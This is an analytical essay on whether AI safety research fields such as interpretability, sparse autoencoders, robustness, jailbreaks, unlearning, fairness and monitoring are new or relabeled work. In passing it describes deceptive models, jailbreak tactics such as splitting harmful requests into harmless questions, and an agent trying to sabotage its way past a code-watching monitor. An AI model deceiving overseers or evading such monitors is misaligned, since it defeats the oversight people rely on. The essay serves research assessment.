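Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers started in March 2020. They studied image classifiers, looking for "circuits", groups of connected neurons that together carry out a small task. Researchers were growing skeptical of the usual way to explain an image classifier's answer, which was to highlight the pixels that had most influenced it. Saphra and Wiegreffe write in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that Olah wanted a term to distinguish the study of circuits from this highlighting. They consider the study of circuits new and important within computer vision.

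The dispute began after the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016. Some used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal numbers. Others studied single neurons, or attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word affects the model's processing of another. Saphra and Wiegreffe think mechanistic research on language continued this field and differed from it more in culture than in methods.

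They found that by 2024 the term could mean any of four things. The last two columns of the table apply each meaning to two invented papers by an NLP group. One paper trains a probe, and the other uses activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes.

| Meaning | What it covers | Probing paper, 2017 | Patching paper, 2020 |
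|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the mechanistic community | No | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Yes | Yes |

The narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic" depends on who wrote a paper, which leads to some odd classifications. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, counted activation patching as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a 2022 paper but didn't count that paper as mechanistic. NLP researchers had used the technique on neural networks two years earlier.

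Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose reserving the term "mechanistic" for causal explanations that evidence could refute. Others would also require a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this requirement would exclude most early mechanistic research, including the discovery of induction heads, the parts of a model that help it continue a repeated pattern such as ABABA. A grant officer who reads "mechanistic" in a proposal should therefore ask whether the researchers plan to intervene on the model's internals, and what result would show that their explanation is wrong.

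### Old ideas under new names

Many mechanistic interpretability researchers entered the field from outside NLP, or outside machine learning, because they worried that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs and forums. When they began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that they were reinventing existing tools. Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found the main NLP workshop on interpretability, said that one paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the mechanistic side's reply that its detailed explanations offered deeper insight into how models behave.

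Stephen Casper, who works in AI safety, made a more specific charge in the forum post *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, arguing that safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of work. The table lists four of Casper's examples, and the last column gives what may still be new in each.

| Safety researchers' version | Older work | What may be new |
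|---|---|---|
| "Polysemanticity" and "superposition": one neuron responds to several unrelated things | Research on "entanglement" since 2012; a 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues that already called words "polysemous" and their embeddings a "superposition" | The focus on neurons in trained image and language models |
| "Contrast-consistent search": a classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to predict when it will say something dishonest | Probes trained without labeled examples | The use of such probes to detect dishonesty |
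| An activation function that makes neurons in the same layer compete | Similar competition in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | The aim of making neurons easier to interpret |
| Detecting deceptive models | Detecting trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model | The model may have developed the behavior without an attacker |

Superposition is probably the strongest example. Arora and colleagues had used nearly the same words for a similar idea, and Casper says that the circuits researchers' 2017 and 2020 papers didn't engage much with the research on entanglement. Casper also acknowledges that a 2022 paper by the same researchers discussed related work much more thoroughly.

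The comparison with trojans is weaker. A commenter objected that whether a model is deceptive depends on how it reasons, and that a deceptive model may not behave very differently from an honest one. So a trojan detector that looks for a sudden change in behavior could miss a deceptive model.

Another critic thought it was normal for two groups to study one topic under different names. In the critic's experience, researchers often publish on the same idea but rarely do exactly the same technical work. The critic wanted Casper to name a result that safety researchers had claimed as new and the earlier paper that contained it. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but thought that in this case it had caused "generational confusion and insularity".

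The critic's test is the right one for deciding whether someone only renamed an idea, and Casper's post mostly doesn't meet it. It shows that safety researchers used old concepts without giving enough credit, but not that they repeated old experiments. Still, someone who searches for "superposition" will miss the papers on entanglement, some of which contain methods that Casper thinks safety researchers could use. Even *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, whose author regrets how hard alignment researchers tried to fit in with machine learning, credits ML researchers with pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and better grounded in existing literature.

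### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning

Sparse autoencoders are a good technique on which to try the critic's test. They became popular after promising results from Anthropic in 2023, and researchers use them to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations (the numbers its neurons produce for a given text) as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Dictionary learning is an older family of methods with the same goal. If x is the activations, D is the list of features and a records how strongly each feature is present, both look for a D and an a that make this sum small:

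‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its weight. Suppose the list contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8), so neither description has any error. The penalty is 7λ for the pair of features and 5λ for the single one, so both methods would use the single feature.

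They differ in how they find a. Classical dictionary learning solves a separate optimization problem for every x, whereas a sparse autoencoder trains a small network to calculate a in one step:

a = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets W and b. This is much faster than a full search when there are billions of activations, though the search might find a slightly better answer for any one of them.

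The method is therefore old, and Subramanian and colleagues had already applied it to language in 2018, when they trained a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings. The question is partly new, because a word's embedding is fixed, while activations show what a model is computing as it reads a particular text. Researchers can also get better evidence by changing a feature while the model runs and seeing whether the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that such checks are resource-intensive, and that many criticisms of older probes, including a lack of causal evidence, also apply to sparse autoencoders.

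This looks like an old method, dictionary learning, applied to a new object, language model activations, on a much larger scale. It isn't a good example of renaming, since the Anthropic paper uses the old name in its subtitle, "Decomposing language models with dictionary learning". To measure how much the newer version adds, someone could run an older algorithm on the same activations with the same number of features. They could then compare the errors when both use equally few features at a time, and test whether changing a feature affects the model as expected. If the two did equally well, the main advance would be speed.

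Whether the features are useful is a separate question. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that practical uses of them have generally failed to outperform simpler methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, says that probes and other methods from the wider field may complement mechanistic analysis or, in some cases, replace it.

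### NLP researchers who took up the label

The renaming complaint is about safety researchers, but NLP researchers have also changed their vocabulary. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how many of them began to call their work mechanistic, and explain why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Charities connected to effective altruism had given out millions of dollars for mechanistic research. *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that people now often class probing, which is much older than the label, as a mechanistic method. An NLP group could therefore have trained the same kind of probe since 2017 and changed only what it called the work.

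This is relabeling in the ordinary sense, and it has probably happened quite often. But the evidence is about incentives and vocabulary. Saphra and Wiegreffe didn't compare any group's experiments before and after it adopted the term. Some groups clearly took up new methods as well, since Saphra and Wiegreffe say the study of circuits has inspired NLP researchers.

The circuits researchers did more than rename existing work. Their approach was new in computer vision. For language models, they mostly used methods similar to existing ones, but they got some new results. In their work on induction heads, for example, they explained how pairs of attention heads work together, whereas earlier studies had described heads one at a time.

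Funding for this area may shrink, and how researchers respond would help show who had relabeled their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that Dan Hendrycks had called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) The article also reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its mechanistic work. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that if the alignment community turns away from mechanistic interpretability, many researchers will leave the field while others keep studying the same things. If an NLP group then dropped the word "mechanistic" but kept its probes, it would be doing what Jones first predicted nanoscientists would do.

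### Small changes to images, and the language of security

Robustness researchers argued about framing well before alignment had much funding. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier misclassify it. Many researchers then proposed defenses, often arguing that these would make systems more secure.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed these papers and found that more than fifty used much the same rules. The attacker receives an image x at random and may add a change δ, as long as its size stays below a limit ε. Usually the attacker looks for the change that

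maximizes L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and L measures how wrong the classifier is. The limit is meant to keep the change invisible, but it is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left is hardly noticeable, yet it changes so many pixel values that it usually exceeds the limit.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that someone would want to attack by slightly changing a given input, and couldn't find a compelling one. Many papers mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but such an attacker could just knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. People who send spam or malware write whatever gets through, rather than making small changes to a random example. Researchers had studied those attackers for years, but the newer papers made little reference to that work.

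The evidence was weak even by the field's own standards. Later tests showed that 18 proposed defenses were less robust than their papers reported.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's coauthors and a pioneer of this research, made a similar point in a 2018 talk, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. He called the small-change problem a toy game that was useful for basic research because it was clear and difficult, but not a current problem in applied security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) listed security as one of three common reasons to study defenses. Another was that the failures reveal a large gap between how people and machines make decisions. *Ares* (2022) reported that the usual threat model still hadn't convinced practitioners, and that one organization said such attacks looked "futuristic".

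Defenders of the toy game reasonably argue that a system that can't withstand tiny changes won't withstand larger ones, so passing the test is necessary for security even if it isn't sufficient. This argument justifies the experiments but not the stories about stop signs used to motivate them. Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that a sign detector would be better if it resisted invisible changes but made more mistakes on ordinary signs.

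The robustness papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed had a security framing that their content didn't support. The survey didn't follow individual labs, so it can't show how many had first studied small changes for another reason and added the language of security later. For someone judging an alignment proposal, the more useful lesson is that the introductions to a robustness lab's earlier papers may misdescribe the research. If a lab that wrote about hackers in 2018 now writes about misaligned AI, and its experiment still adds small changes to images, alignment may be the second label it has given the same kind of research.

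### Attacks on language models

Many robustness researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, and some now call their work safety research. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the problem changed. Nicholas Carlini, one of the coauthors, broke many of the earlier defenses in his tests. The table compares the older problem with jailbreaks.

| | Small changes to images | Jailbreaks |
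|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | An output that the developer forbids |
| Limits on the attacker | A maximum change per pixel, such as 8/255 | Usually none on the input; some studies also let the attacker retrain the model |
| Strongest attacks | Automated search | Often people, who still outperform programs |
| Measure of success | Share of images misclassified | Usually another language model's opinion of whether the output is harmful |
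| Defenses | Some with mathematical guarantees | Mostly patches without guarantees |
| System under test | A fixed model that researchers know in full | Often a product that a company updates without notice |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column is new, so a lab that made this move changed its research, whatever it called the work before or after. The most surprising change is in the accepted evidence, which in some ways got worse. Many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A company that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get an almost perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge would miss. A change in research direction can lower a lab's standard of proof, so a grant officer shouldn't assume that new methods are better.

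Work on unlearning shifted in the same way but kept its name. The original goal was to remove the influence of particular training examples, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen them, and researchers had exact solutions for this. For language models, the goal is usually to remove everything a model knows about a topic, such as biological weapons, while keeping its knowledge of related science. There is no agreed definition of success, and the attacker may be allowed to retrain the model. If a lab published papers on unlearning in both periods, the later ones address a much harder question, even though they may look like a continuation of the earlier work.

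Rando and colleagues think these changes have made progress harder to achieve and to measure. They also give the opposing view, that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real security problems, which would answer the complaint Gilmer and colleagues had made. One could also argue that jailbreaks are easier to prevent in one respect, because a model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier must resist fake cats while still recognizing real ones. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is difficult even to define what "never" would mean.

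They recommend that authors say whether a paper is about a real security problem or scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. Gilmer and colleagues asked for much the same thing seven years earlier. This would also help outsiders, because a lab that claims to study a real danger should be able to describe who would carry out the attack and why they wouldn't choose an easier one.

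*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from 2016, listed robustness to "distributional shift" as one of its five problems, so the label "safety" isn't entirely new in robustness research. The problem concerned systems that meet conditions different from those in training, not attackers who can change each pixel of an image by a limited amount. A lab that cites the agenda to show that it has always worked on safety should have tested for such shifts.

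### Fairness as value alignment

That list of five problems included robustness but not fairness. Some researchers who study bias now describe it as a problem of value alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. The argument that bias always belonged there is that fair treatment is a human value, and a system that denies people loans because of their race doesn't act in accordance with it. Roytburg and Miller regard the work of both the ethics and safety communities as alignment in this broad sense. They also see overlap in technical goals, since ethics researchers who want transparent decisions and safety researchers who want to interpret models both have to deal with systems that nobody understands.

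Safety and ethics researchers usually ask different questions. When a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to conclude that someone gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers look at the society that produced its data and at who decided to use it. Roytburg and Miller summarize the difference as control versus justice. Ethics researchers often propose remedies that an experiment on a model can't test, such as regulation or giving affected people a say in the design.

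A system can also be aligned without being fair, or fair without being aligned. Suppose an employer asks for a system that picks applicants who resemble its past hires, most of whom are men. A system that does this perfectly is aligned with its user's intentions but treats women unfairly. A system that lies equally often to everyone passes a test for unequal treatment but wouldn't satisfy people who worry about alignment. Much of fairness research is part of alignment research if "alignment" means following human values, but it isn't automatically part of it if the word means following the intentions of developers or users.

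Some ethics researchers reject any association with alignment, arguing that attention to speculative extreme risks takes money and talent away from work on harms that people already suffer. Those who do adopt the alignment label are therefore probably not typical of the field. But engineers complain that calls for justice are often too vague to implement, which may encourage fairness researchers to present their work in alignment's more technical terms.

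Research on whose values a model should follow is harder to classify as relabeled or new. In a typical study, researchers give a model questions from an opinion survey and check which groups' answers its own most resemble. The concern about whom a system serves comes from ethics, but these studies often examine the preference training that developers call alignment. They also need different evidence from a standard bias test. A test of face recognition can compare error rates, such as 8% for one group and 14% for another, because every face has a right answer. But if a model's opinions match those of city dwellers more closely than those of farmers, nobody can say which match would be correct without first deciding whose opinions should count.

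A fairness lab that moved from error rates to this kind of study would have a new question and a new standard of evidence. A lab that still compares error rates but now calls them a measure of "value alignment" has relabeled its work. Blodgett and colleagues found that papers on bias often name harms their techniques can't measure, so there is reason to check whether a lab has changed its research or only its description. It would be unfair to accuse a lab of relabeling if it has always described bias as a failure to respect human values, because neither its framing nor its content has changed.

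Safety and ethics researchers seem to adopt each other's vocabulary more easily than they collaborate. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both the safety and the ethics lists, yet just 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two communities. Many of these authors may have changed only their wording, while others may have found a real connection between the fields without having a coauthor from the other community.

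Governments have also changed what they count as AI safety. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias research that someone had called "AI safety" in 2024 now fell outside the institute's priorities, although the research was the same. The renaming reflects the government's funding priorities and doesn't settle whether fairness belongs in alignment. But when the institute launched the Alignment Project that July, a fairness lab seeking funding had a reason to describe its work in terms of values instead of bias.

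### When research on extreme risks becomes product safety

A forum post from 2026 criticizes researchers who started in alignment and kept the label as their work changed. They begin with the danger of superintelligent AI, then test their ideas on today's models. According to the post, they often end up doing evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring that any company would need before selling a product. If so, their problem has shifted from how to align a superintelligent system to how to make a chatbot safe enough to release, though they still describe it in the same words. Since companies have a commercial reason to pay for this work, the post argues that charities shouldn't fund it as though it were neglected.

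The post also argues that researchers misread their results. "Misaligned" can mean that a system pursues goals of its own, or just that training failed to produce the behavior its developers wanted. According to the post, if researchers give a model conflicting instructions and it chooses an alarming option, they have shown that current training is fragile but not that the model has hidden goals. The distinction is useful, and a careful paper should state which of the two its experiment could detect.

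The post is less convincing when it says that current models are too inconsistent to plan or coordinate a long deception. That depends on the model, and it already looks doubtful for the strongest systems of 2026. As models improve, a test that once measured only how well they could play along with a scenario may start to measure a dangerous capability.

Companies also won't necessarily do the work well just because they have a reason to do it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that company reviewers searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. An outside group might run the same evaluation as a company and publish a result the company would have withheld. That is a good reason for a charity to fund the evaluation, but the group should then describe its work as independent oversight, not as work on superintelligence.

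Work on monitoring illustrates the distinction. Suppose two teams build software that watches an AI agent as it writes code. One team measures how often the monitor catches ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, and is satisfied when only one in 10,000 gets through. The other assumes that the agent knows about the monitor and is trying to get past it, and counts a single successful act of sabotage as a failure. Both teams could introduce their work with the same paragraph about losing control of AI, but the second team's test is closer to that danger. The first team has built a useful product feature, though a company might want to buy the second team's monitor too.

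The post's claim that a lot of safety research has drifted in this way is only an impression, because it names few projects and doesn't count how many have drifted. The claim is most plausible for red-teaming, where the same attack can serve a product launch or a study of extreme risk. It is least plausible for research that is useful only if the model is working against its overseers, since a company that just wanted a reliable chatbot would have little reason to fund it.
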